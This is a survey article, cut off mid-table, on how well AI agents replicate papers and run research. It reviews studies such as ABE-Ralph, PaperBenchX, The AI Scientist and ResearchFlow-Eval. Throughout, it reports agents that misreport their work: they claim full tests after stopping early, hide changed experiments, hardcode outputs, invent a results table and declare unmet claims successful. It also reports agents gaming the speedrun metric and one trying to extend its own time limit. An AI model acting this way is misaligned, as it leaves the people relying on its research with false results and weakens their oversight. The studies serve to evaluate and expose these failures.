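Code is faithful if it carries out the method and the experiment that the paper describes. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, checked for this in 30 attempts by their own system, ABE-Ralph, to redo well-known experiments from 12 areas of machine learning. The system's execution rate was 93%, or 28 of the 30 attempts, but only 13 attempts passed all the checks. The other 17 had one or more of these problems:

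| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early but reporting a full test | 16 | The agent tested one of three required versions of an image generator and skipped the baseline. |
| Changing the experiment without reporting it | 6 | A download failed, so the agent trained a language model from scratch instead of starting from the trained version. |
| Replacing the core of the method | 5 | The text generator did not work, so the agent looked up exact matches instead. |
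| Reversing the conclusion by working at a small scale | 4 | With little data or training, a simple network beat the one that the paper had found to be better. |
| Saving correct numbers under the wrong names | 2 | The grading program could not find the scores. |

The last problem is only a formatting error, but the others can lead a reader to a false conclusion about the paper. If all 13 clean attempts ran, about 15 of the 28 programs that ran still had a problem.

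Comparing numbers with the paper does not reliably reveal such failures. Suppose *m* and *b* are the agent's results for the method and the baseline, and *m\** and *b\** are the paper's. ABE-Ralph's numerical check requires the better of the two to be the same in both cases, and the method's result to be close to the published one:

*sign(m − b) = sign(m\* − b\*)* and *|m − m\*| / |m\*| ≤ ε*.

If the paper reports 80% for the method and 75% for the baseline, a lookup table that scores 79% against a baseline of 74% would pass a numerical check with a tolerance of 5%. When Yu and colleagues switched off each check in turn, the system's average score fell by 0.7 points out of 100 without the numerical check and by 5.5 points without the check that compares the code and logs with the paper's claims.

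These results come from one system, whose own automated checks decided which attempts were clean and may have missed some problems or flagged some harmless changes. But other studies that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise have similar findings. In one, automated checkers with access to the logs caught nearly all the failed runs but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. In another, which ran ten models in the Claude Code scaffold, three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

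### The newest models outside machine learning

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 93 papers from fields such as antenna design, optics, chemistry and robotics. The agent receives the paper, a description of the experiment to rebuild and the specialised simulation software. Evaluators then delete all the agent's results, rerun its code from scratch and grade only what this second run produces. An agent whose code never runs therefore scores almost nothing, unlike on PaperBench.

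GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.1%. It scored above 90%, which Wu and colleagues count as a full replication, on only 13 of the 93 papers. Qwen3.8-Max averaged 46.8% and fully replicated five papers. For 71 of the papers, none of the ten agents produced a full replication.

The rubrics score three stages separately. Averaged over all ten agents, the scores were 62.7% for setting up the model of the physical system, 61.8% for running it and 42.9% for validation, which tests whether the processed results support the paper's claim. In 304 attempts, the agent scored at least 80% on both of the first two stages, but only 53 of those attempts fully replicated the paper. On one task, about a component that passes light between a fibre and a chip, Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 41.9% for validation.

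Difficulty also varied by field, with average scores of 84.3% in computational materials science and 34.1% for radio-frequency filters. A single overall score for replicating science would hide that difference. Most benchmarks of research code cover only machine learning.

### Training an agent to replicate papers

Falck and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness by training an agent, Faraday. It is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Faraday decides what to do and can leave the coding to Codex with GPT-5.5, a much larger model.

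The team made 310 tasks from 100 papers, removing one figure of results for each task. Faraday has an hour and one seventh of a graphics processor to run the experiment behind the missing figure. Often the full experiment would take too long, so the agent has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim. ABE-Ralph sometimes reversed a paper's conclusion in this situation.

Another coding agent then inspects the work, with access to the original figure, and can rerun the code. It gives five scores between 0 and 1:

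1. how closely the new figure matches the original;
2. how well the results support the paper's claim;
3. whether the experiment is the one that the paper describes;
4. how well the agent used its computing time;
5. whether the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat.

The reward is the average of the five. During training, Faraday attempts each task several times, and the training method strengthens the behaviour in attempts that score above the group's average. The judge also estimates how much each step contributed, so one good decision in a long attempt can receive more of the credit.

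Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks, the field it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences that it had not seen. On the tasks from other sciences, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday more often built the mechanism a paper describes, while the other agents were more likely to hardcode the expected output.

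GPT-5.5 was available for the coding in both cases, once directed by Faraday and once on its own. Some unfaithful code therefore seems to come from poor decisions about what to build and what to leave out, rather than from weak programming. This fits the later evidence that coding is not the main bottleneck.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because Faraday trained on scores from the same kind of judge that later compared it with the other agents. It may have learned to produce work that this judge scores highly. To test the judge, the team had 20 researchers make 117 rankings of the agents' attempts. The researchers also preferred Faraday in cases where the judge had rated it higher, but this is little evidence about cases where the judge rated another agent higher.

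### Contamination

A benchmark becomes easier when its answers enter the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. The authors' code for almost all the PaperBench papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought that the models of early 2025 had probably not been trained on it, but expected that later models might be. A rule against visiting the authors' website does not help if the model has already memorized the code. Falck and colleagues chose well-known papers, some from the 1990s, to make the ranking easier for people, but this also makes it more likely that the results were in the models' training data.

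*PaperBenchX* makes it harder for a model to score well from memory. Its makers have published only 12 of the 93 tasks, and an agent gains little from remembering a published number because its code has to produce the evidence again. The papers themselves are public, though, so a model may still remember the methods they describe.

Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole rise in scores. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe Terminal-Bench Science, a 2026 benchmark of 70 tasks from real research. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 10% on it, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. These differences between successive models are too large to come mainly from memorised answers.

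### The judge's mistakes

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench submission, so Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, which cost about $66 per submission. Measured against human grades, its F1 score was 0.83. A stronger model, o1, reached 0.84 but cost about $830. On *PaperBenchX*, GPT-5.6 Sol graded every agent, including itself.

Random mistakes matter less when a rubric has hundreds of items, but they still distort the total. Suppose a submission truly meets a share *s* of the requirements, and the judge wrongly rejects a share *r* of the correct items and wrongly accepts a share *a* of the others. The reported score is then

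*s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a*.

If *r* and *a* are both 0.17, a submission that deserves a score of 21% gets 31%, and a perfect one gets only 83%. A judge with these error rates could not give an average of 93%, however good the code was.

Qwen's judge, Claude Opus 4.6, must therefore reject correct code less often than this. It may be more accurate than o3-mini, more lenient, or both, and Qwen's page gives no error rate for it. It also had to grade the code without seeing it run, which Starace and colleagues say cannot be done with full certainty. The rise from 43.4% to 93.0% therefore reflects both better agents and a different judge. Regrading o1's 2025 submissions with Claude Opus 4.6 would show how much of the rise is due to the judge.

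## Whole research projects run by agents

An agent that runs a whole project has to come up with the method, plan a test, write the code and report the results, whereas an agent on PaperBench is given the method. To find out where the project goes wrong, someone has to follow it through its stages or compare the final paper with the code and logs.

### Ideas tested on a ready-made program

The AI Scientist is the best-known system of this kind. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed it with university researchers in Britain and Canada. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which starts from a template consisting of a small, working, human-written program and its baseline results. One of the three templates trains a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, on simple two-dimensional shapes. Another trains a small language model.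 The third studies "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to solve new problems long after memorising its training examples.

A language model proposes changes to the template, each with an experiment plan, and discards ideas that seem too close to papers it finds in a literature search. A coding assistant called Aider then edits the program and runs up to five experiments per idea. If a run fails, Aider receives the error message and can try up to four more times. The system then writes a paper, and an automated reviewer scores it. The scores were supposed to guide later ideas, but to save time, Lu and colleagues generated all the ideas without waiting for them.

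Four models each proposed about 50 ideas per template:

| Model | Ideas | Passed the novelty check | Experiments completed | Papers completed | Average score per template (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | 3.4 to 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | 2.9 to 3.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
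| All | 616 | 515 | 317 | 290 | |

The system completed experiments for 51% of all ideas, or 62% of those that passed the novelty check. Failed experiments eliminated about twice as many ideas as the novelty check, though each model judged the novelty of its own ideas. DeepSeek Coder had the highest execution rate, but Claude's papers scored best on every template. Claude's ideas may have been harder to carry out, so the execution rate alone is not a reliable measure of which model does better research.

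### A project that ran but tested something else

Lu and colleagues closely followed one Claude project, which aimed to help a diffusion model capture both the overall shape of the data and its fine details. The network would have two branches, one reading the original input and the other an enlarged version, and would learn how much weight to give each branch at each step.

Each data point had two coordinates. The code expanded these to four numbers, but the second branch used only the first two, so its "enlarged" input was no larger than the original. The program still ran, and the error measure fell by 12.8% on points arranged in the shape of a dinosaur. The main numbers in the paper matched the logs, but the paper described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 on another dataset as a 3.3% improvement.

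The new network performed better on some of the data, but probably not for the reason given. Lu and colleagues suspect that it worked as a mixture of experts, a common design in which different parts of a network specialise. The automated reviewer gave the paper 5 out of 10 and rejected it. It did not identify the real problem, but came close when it asked for more detail about the enlarged input.

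Their wider list of failures covers both generating ideas and implementing them. The models often proposed very similar ideas, even across separate runs. The implementation failures were more varied. Aider could not implement many of the ideas and got others wrong in ways that were hard to notice. The system made unfair comparisons between networks of different sizes and sometimes misjudged which of two numbers was larger. An early version invented a table of results because it was prompted to include one. When experiments took too long, the system sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of speeding up the code. The longer list of implementation failures is only weak evidence that implementation went worse, because bugs are easier to recognise than mediocre ideas.

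### Searching a tree of experiments

A later version needs no template. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature*, describe how it writes its own starting program and then works through four stages:

1. It gets a simple version of the experiment to run.
2. It tunes settings such as the learning rate.
3. It carries out the main experiments.
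4. It removes parts of the method one at a time to find out which of them matter.

In each stage, the system builds a tree in which every node is one program with its plan, results and plots. If the program crashes, or a model that can read images finds a fault in the plots, the system marks the node as buggy. It then extends several nodes at once, sometimes choosing a buggy one to repair and otherwise a promising one to improve. Some nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary. At the end of a stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next. If a program fails, the project can continue on other branches.

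With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as planned. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so three average papers would typically have produced two acceptances, with one or none about 22% of the time.

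People had selected the most promising output at each stage and checked that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. This selection removed the failures that would show how reliable the system is at development. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without human help, along with others. They also list its common failures, which include naive or underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea and errors in the experiments.

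The team also judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. According to Kong and colleagues, no fully automated system consistently met the standards of major venues as of mid-2026.

Yamada and colleagues found that papers scored higher with newer models and more computing time, but the scores came from an automated reviewer. On conference papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers, but it was much more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those that the conference had accepted. For human reviewers in a NeurIPS 2021 experiment, the figures were 17% and 52%. Such a lenient reviewer can reveal a trend, but its approval of a particular paper is weak evidence that the paper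 is good.

### Four attempts and three failures

Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra tried a simpler system, in which six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work and Claude Code wrote the programs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports what happened to four ideas, each combining two published papers. Before choosing them, Trehan and Chopra asked the papers' authors how good and feasible the ideas were, so the four had passed a stricter check than most AI ideas get.

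| Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Get several agents to cooperate without having trained together | Failed during implementation |
| Plan ahead with a model of an unpredictable environment | Failed at evaluation |
| Train such a model to reproduce what matters in an image instead of every pixel | Failed at evaluation |
| Detect attempts to bypass a language model's safety training by measuring how much its answers vary | Published |

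The second project lost its original idea during development. The plan was to combine an existing world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action, with a method that searches through possible actions, and to use planning errors to train the world model. Training ran into time limits after 1% of the steps. Claude Code treated the delay as a fault in the program and rewrote it around a simpler, standard method for learning which actions to take. It described the new version as more efficient and more in line with current research.

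Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and it contributed to all three failures. They name five other patterns. Agents fell back on habits from their training data, such as installing an old version of a library when asked to search for the newest. In long sessions, they forgot earlier decisions and made up new settings. They declared success despite obvious failures, lacked knowledge of the field, and had poor judgement about which experiments were worth running. The last two are as much problems of planning as of coding. A good planner might also have noticed that the second project needed too much computing time.

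The successful paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. It reported that the detection method can fail on models with stronger safety training, a negative result like that of The AI Scientist's workshop paper. People checked the code for both papers. Negative results need an especially careful code check because a bug can also make a good method fail.

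Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate. People also stopped most of the failing experiments, so nobody knows how many the agents could have fixed.

### Comparing papers with their code and logs

Newer systems produce many more papers. *FARS* (2026) describes a system of the same name, from the company Analemma, that produced 166 papers on 67 AI topics in its first public run. Experts wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers, and the FARS team concludes that the output was fit to review and occasionally strong.

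To examine what lies behind such papers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave three general-purpose coding agents short guidelines and 13 topics in computer science. The agents wrote 117 papers at about $9 each. An automated reviewer from Stanford read only the papers. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and the researchers checked the work by hand:

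| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings differ from the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments not carried out | 18% | 21% | 33% |

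Judged on the paper alone, Claude Code's average score was higher than FARS's 5.06 and between the averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) papers at ICLR 2025. But those two averages are so close that the Stanford reviewer's scores barely distinguish good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers had given the same groups averages of 5.02 and 6.54. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

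The hand checks found that some papers reported numbers that did not match the output files, and that some included baselines the agent had never run. These findings are better evidence than the lower scores in the second row. Different reviewers gave those scores under different instructions, so the difference does not prove that access to the code changed anyone's opinion.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that experimental rigour is the main bottleneck. Their manual checks favour that conclusion because they looked for faults in the experiments and deliberately left out novelty. But the agents' reviews did score novelty, and rigour still scored lowest for every agent. More computing power did not help, as Codex's score fell slightly from 4.51 to 4.26 with faster processors.

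Some of the failures began in the plan. Kimi planned an average of 13.2 experiments per project but spent only 4.1 hours on the whole project. Codex planned 5.7, carried them out more faithfully and reported them honestly. However, its experiments were often too small to support a firm conclusion. Either agent could have done better by matching its plan to the time it would spend.

### Scoring planning and execution in the same run

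Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) score each stage of a project separately in *ResearchFlow-Eval*. They start from a published paper and derive a list of claims the project should establish. Their main task comes from a paper about decoding movement from electrical activity in the brain, which is difficult because implanted electrodes pick up different neurons from one session to the next. Four of the ten claims concern what the method has to do, and six concern what the experiments have to show, for example that the decoder beats every baseline on recordings from two monkeys and a person.

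Each system had one graphics processor and up to 72 hours to go from a literature review to a paper. Two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded the work on 99 items from 0 to 4. The overall score is

*S = 0.3 × planning + 0.5 × execution + 0.2 × analysis and writing*,

with each part on a scale from 0 to 100. Every system ran twice, so each score below is the average of four evaluations. The last two columns are counts from the first run, as graded by Claude.

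| System | Planning | Execution | Overall | Claims reported as successful | Claims that met the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.2 | 56.1 | 63.4 | 8 | 3 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 77.8 | 65.6 | 70.6 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 52.5 | 57.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi Code, K3 | 64.2 | 57.9 | 59.5 | 2 | 3 |
| ARIS, GPT-5.5 | 54.1 | 36.4 | 43.0 | 8 | 1 |
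| Orchestra, GPT-5.5 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 39.2 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoResearchClaw, GPT-5.5 | 40.6 | 18.4 | 21.4 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepScientist, GPT-5.5 | 59.1 | 21.4 | 37.3 | 0 | 0 |

The systems averaged 60.9 on planning and 42.2 on execution, and every system did better at planning. Within execution, they scored 56.8 for writing the components of the method and 26.8 for the quality of the results. The gap between planning and execution was smaller, about 14 points, for the general-purpose agents in the first five rows, so the four research-specific systems account for much of the average difference.

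The instructions already contained the research question, the core idea and a suggested type of network, so these numbers are not evidence that agents are better at forming ideas than at developing them. "Planning" here means reviewing the literature, stating claims, specifying the method and designing the experiments. The two scores also come from different lists of requirements, and the execution list may be harder to satisfy.

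### Reported and verified success

In the first run, the nine systems together reported success on 37 claims, but only 14 of the 90 required claims met their criteria. Kimi and the GPT-5.5 version of Codex, however, each met one more claim than they reported. GPT-5.6 Sol met three claims, all within about 16 minutes of starting the experiments, but the number it counted as met rose to eight over the next hour and a quarter.

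Part of this mismatch comes from the design of the test, because the systems wrote their own claims without seeing the official criteria. One criterion required the decoder to keep at least 60% of its accuracy with only 20% of the neurons. GPT-5.6 Sol ran a weaker test, with 70% of the neurons, and counted the claim as established. Other failures had nothing to do with hidden criteria. The same system reported success for its decoder, although the decoder did worse on the human recordings than one of the baselines the system had chosen.

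Repeated attempts seldom turned a failure into a success. On the claim about beating every baseline, GPT-5.6 Sol improved its accuracy on one monkey from 0.49 to 0.54 (1 is perfect) over six attempts and still missed the criterion. Three other systems' final scores were almost the same as their first. Most systems also stopped early. The general-purpose agents were instructed to keep working on unmet claims until they had used 90% of their time, but Codex with GPT-5.5 stopped work on the whole project after 18 minutes.

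### What changes with correct inputs

Jiang and colleagues also had three of the agents do each stage separately, giving them the original paper's output from the earlier stages. With the paper's plan to work from, execution scores rose by 19.5 points for Codex with GPT-5.5, 31.4 for Claude Code and 18.9 for Kimi Code. Across both runs and both judges, the share of claims judged to have met their criteria rose from 19% to 58%. These gains suggest that the agents' low execution scores were partly due to their own weaker plans.

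Much of the weakness in execution therefore comes from earlier stages. The size of the effect is uncertain because the better inputs included the official claims and success criteria, so the agents had a sound plan but also knew what the judges would look for.

Agents may also fail to notice that their own plans are incomplete. Ma and colleagues asked models both to find a missing decision and to judge whether a description was complete enough to code. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 31% of the incomplete descriptions and rejected 34% of the complete ones, so a simple check before coding would miss many gaps and cause many false alarms. When it named the wrong gap, its answer was usually unrelated to the decision that was missing.

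The same model could write a complete description once it had the missing detail. In 50 real cases, human annotators judged 14% of its descriptions ready to code when it worked from the incomplete text, and 98% when Ma and colleagues supplied the detail. In a real project, nobody has that detail ready. The model can search the original paper's files for it, but this resolved only a quarter of 20 test cases, even though the gap had already been identified.

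An agent that does not recognise a gap in the plan has no reason to ask about it, and will probably fill it with whatever is easiest to code. This could explain some of the drift that Trehan and Chopra observed, though in the world-model project the agent abandoned an explicit plan.

### Newer models and unreliable judges

With Codex as the scaffold for all three models, the overall score rose from 45.0 with GPT-5.5 to 63.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.6 with GPT-6 Astra. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, planning and execution improved by similar amounts. From Sol to Astra, planning rose by less than 3 points and execution by more than 9, so the newest model narrowed the gap mainly by running better experiments.

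One generous evaluation inflates Astra's average. Claude gave Astra's second run 92.3 overall, while Astra itself gave it 63.5. Claude awarded full marks for completing all ten claims even though it counted only three as meeting their criteria, which the grading rules require for full marks. Without Claude's grades for the second run, Astra would average 63.3, Sol 57.2 and GPT-5.5 43.7, so the order would stay the same. The two judges also ranked the nine systems almost identically, which makes their rankings more trustworthy than their scores.

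The second task, about forecasting with very small models, casts more doubt on the order. Execution again scored well below planning (41.8 against 66.9), but GPT-5.6 Sol met all 11 claims, while GPT-6 Astra met none despite a nearly perfect experiment plan. These figures are weak evidence that Sol is the better researcher, because they come from one run and one judge. They do show that results can depend heavily on the task, and Jiang and colleagues have tested only two.

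### Why research scaffolds did not help

ARIS and Orchestra add research skills to Codex, such as a second model that reviews the work. AutoResearchClaw and DeepScientist organise the whole project themselves. With GPT-5.5, all four scored lower than Codex alone. ARIS made 28 attempts at its claims and DeepScientist made 34, compared with 9 for Codex alone, but neither met more claims than Codex did. The extra structure did not make the agent better at recognising why a result was inadequate.

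A fixed sequence of steps can also be fragile. AutoResearchClaw failed at the same step in both runs, once because of a missing import and once because it misidentified the dataset, so it never produced a usable result. A general-purpose agent can change course after such an error, but a system with fixed steps can recover only if its designers foresaw the error.

The comparison was not entirely fair to AutoResearchClaw and DeepScientist, because they did not get all the instructions that Jiang and colleagues had refined in trials with other agents. One missing instruction was to keep checking on experiments running in the background. A scaffold's value may also depend on the model inside it. On the second task, where GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5, Orchestra had the highest overall score of the eight systems, 79.1 compared with 75.6 for Codex alone, although it met 8 of the 11 claims and Codex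 met all of them.

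## Experiments that separate choosing ideas from coding them

Researchers can test ideas separately from coding by keeping the coder the same and changing only the ideator, the model or person that proposes the ideas. The R&D-Agent team did this on a small scale by having GPT-4.1 code another model's ideas, and the randomised trial did it with people as the coders. Two studies from 2026 use a language model as the coder instead, which makes it practical to test far more ideas.

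### A program that tests ideas in bulk

Chenglei Si, who led the randomised trial, also helped to build an automated executor, a system that codes and runs ideas without human help. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, describe its three parts:

1. The implementer receives a batch of ideas in plain language. For each idea, a language model reads a working baseline program and writes ten alternative sets of changes to it. If a set does not fit into the program, the model sees the error log and can revise its changes up to twice. The implementer keeps the first set that fits.
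2. The scheduler works out what hardware the new program needs and puts it in a queue.
3. The worker runs the program on graphics processors and uploads the scores and logs. If the program crashes, the worker stops.

The model therefore gets no second chance after a crash, and Si and colleagues describe no check that the code matches the idea.

The first task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Loss measures the error in predicting text, so lower is better. The executor trains each version for 25 minutes, so that every idea gets the same amount of time, and gives it a reward of 1/loss. The team measured the time to reach 3.28 only for the best version.

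The second task is to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model's mathematics. The baseline program trains the model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours attempts that beat their group's average, as Faraday's training does. An idea's score is the highest accuracy the model reaches on a set of validation problems within a fixed time.

Agents can cheat on both scores. In early trials of the speedrun task, ideators several times changed the network so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict. The team then froze the evaluation settings and wrote a test function that makes the network predict one piece of text at a time. For the mathematics task, the team moved the scoring code to a separate file that the executor could not read or change. Luck can still raise the final score, because the team uses the same validation problems to choose the best idea and to score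 it.

### What happened when GPT-5 wrote the code

Three models first coded 50 of their own ideas for each task. On the speedrun task, Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had execution rates of about 90% or more, well above GPT-5's. Then GPT-5 coded the ideas of every model. These are the execution rates for Sonnet's ideas:

| Task | Coded by Sonnet | Coded by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84% | 42% |
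| Speedrun | 90% | 78% |

The ideas were the same in both columns, so the drop on the mathematics task, from 42 working programs to 21, comes from the executor. The smaller drop on the speedrun task, from 45 to 39, could be due to chance.

This makes ideators harder to compare, because each ideator's average and best scores cover only the ideas that ran. With GPT-5 as the coder, half of Sonnet's otherwise workable mathematics ideas were left out of its scores, perhaps including its best one. The losses are probably not random, since according to Si and colleagues, code usually failed when an idea needed complicated changes or software that was not installed. A weak shared coder therefore favours ideators with simple ideas. Letting each model code its own ideas doesn't solve the problem, because its score then depends on both its ideas and its coding.

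The experiment also can't show why GPT-5 did worse. GPT-5 may be a weaker coder, or Sonnet may be better at following its own proposals, since each one came with a short description of the code changes. Having Sonnet code GPT-5's ideas would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

### Searching with the results of earlier ideas

The team next tested whether a model proposes better ideas when it can see how earlier ones turned out. It used an evolutionary search, which works in rounds:

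1. The model proposes 50 ideas for the mathematics task or 80 for the speedrun task, and the executor tests them all.
2. For half of the next batch, the model sees earlier ideas that beat the baseline and writes variants that combine their strengths.
3. For the other half, it sees a random selection of earlier ideas and has to propose something completely different.
4. The executor tests the new batch and adds the results to the record. In later rounds, the share of variants grows and the share of new ideas shrinks.

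After ten rounds, a model has proposed 500 ideas for mathematics or 800 for the speedrun. The search changes only the model's prompt and leaves its weights alone. Each model coded its own ideas, with these results:

| | Mathematics, accuracy | Speedrun, training time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

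The human result in mathematics comes from the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task as an assignment. The best of the search's hundreds of ideas beat that result by 0.6 points, which is too small a lead to show that the search did better. That idea came from Sonnet, which found that a simpler rule than GRPO worked better in this set-up and then tuned the settings. The best ideas from Opus and GPT-5 reached 61.6% and 60.0%.

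On the speedrun, Opus made training 1.8 times faster than the baseline, while the human record was 17 times faster. But Opus's search had far less time than the people did. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, counted 77 speedrun records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026 and classified each by how original its idea was. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a schedule, together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speed-up of 31 times. A slow baseline can therefore be made much faster without any deep idea, and Opus achieved only a small part of that speed-up.

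Seeing earlier results did help. With GPT-5 on the speedrun task, the search clearly beat sampling the same number of ideas (up to 240) and keeping the best. But only Opus kept improving over the ten rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

Ideas that changed the algorithm were riskier than ideas that only changed its settings. GPT-5's algorithmic ideas for the speedrun had a higher average loss than its changes to settings (3.894 compared with 3.254), but the best algorithmic idea had a lower loss than the best change to settings (3.170 compared with 3.195).

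A good idea can still get a poor score. For the mathematics task, Sonnet proposed a bonus for answers that differ from others to the same problem, much like a method in a recent paper. When the executor tested a version of it, accuracy fell to 19.2%, far below the baseline. The code was supposed to add the bonus to every answer, right or wrong, which may have rewarded unusual mistakes. Nobody tested whether a better version would have worked.

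### Why training raised the average but not the best result

Si and colleagues also tried to train an ideator with reinforcement learning. They used Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, and rewarded each idea with its score from the executor, or zero if the code failed. In each round, the model proposed 128 ideas for the speedrun or 256 for mathematics. Testing the speedrun ideas in parallel took 1,024 graphics processors.

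The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 on the speedrun and from 0.253 to 0.343 on mathematics. The best reward in each round went up and down without a clear trend.

The size of the rewards helps to explain this. On the speedrun, a program that only matches the baseline earns 1/3.255, or about 0.307. The best program from the evolutionary search would earn 1/3.141, or about 0.318. Getting the code to run is therefore worth 0.307, and improving it from the baseline to the best known result is worth another 0.011. Suppose a safe idea matches the baseline and runs 95% of the time, while an ambitious one equals the best result but runs only half the time. Their average rewards are

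*0.95 × 0.307 ≈ 0.29* and *0.50 × 0.318 ≈ 0.16*.

Reinforcement learning favours the safe idea. A researcher would prefer the ambitious one, because its code only has to work once.

Qwen3-30B learned to propose safe ideas. In the first round of training, 51 of its 128 speedrun ideas were one of two simple changes, either replacing a standard way of rescaling numbers inside the network with another or averaging several saved versions of the model. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model also reasoned less before proposing an idea, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning failed to run more often.

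The average reward may have risen only because more programs ran, not because the ideas improved. If every working program only matched the baseline, an increase in the execution rate from about 63% to 80% would produce the same rise. The paper converts the average rewards into average losses, which fall from 5.15 to 4.07, but this conversion counts a crashed program as a very bad language model.

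The team tried three remedies, including a penalty for repeating earlier ideas. The penalty kept the ideas varied but did not clearly improve the rewards, and the team stopped all three trials early. A reward that counts only improvement over the baseline might work better, because safe ideas would then receive almost no reward. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) instead trains a model to draft, improve, debug and combine programs. This training covers repairing code as well as proposing changes, so it gives the model less incentive to avoid ideas that are hard to code.

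### TasteVal: the same coder for models and experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared language models with human experts at choosing experiments. The paper defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it tests only design and interpretation.

A model or a person, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code scaffold. Unlike the executor in the earlier study, it can fix bugs and rerun an experiment if the first attempt did not follow the description. It may not fill important gaps or suggest what to try next, and it isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. The Researcher never sees the code. A separate model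 rejects descriptions that are too vague, and another checks the Coder's reports for advice.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one unused task. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages, to train a small model that predicts all nine well. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. A simple first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The task is data-centric because its product is a dataset, and the Researcher's ideas concern what goes into it.

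Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100 processor. The Researcher sees scores on a validation set, but the final result comes from a hidden test set. The 24 experts had worked on related research, and the team paid each one to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

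### How the efficiency measure works

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much processor time two attempts need to reach the same score. Because they rarely finish level, the comparison uses the final score of the weaker attempt:

*multiplier = expert's processor hours / model's processor hours*.

The weaker attempt is counted as taking all 40 hours, and the stronger one as taking only the time it needed to reach the weaker one's final score. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert reaches the model's final score after only 4 hours, the multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1.

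Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers by multiplying them together and taking a root, so 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. For models far from human level, they compare the model with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 instead and convert the result. Most models made six attempts at each task. The table gives some of the results, with the range of plausible values (the 95% interval) in brackets:

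| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
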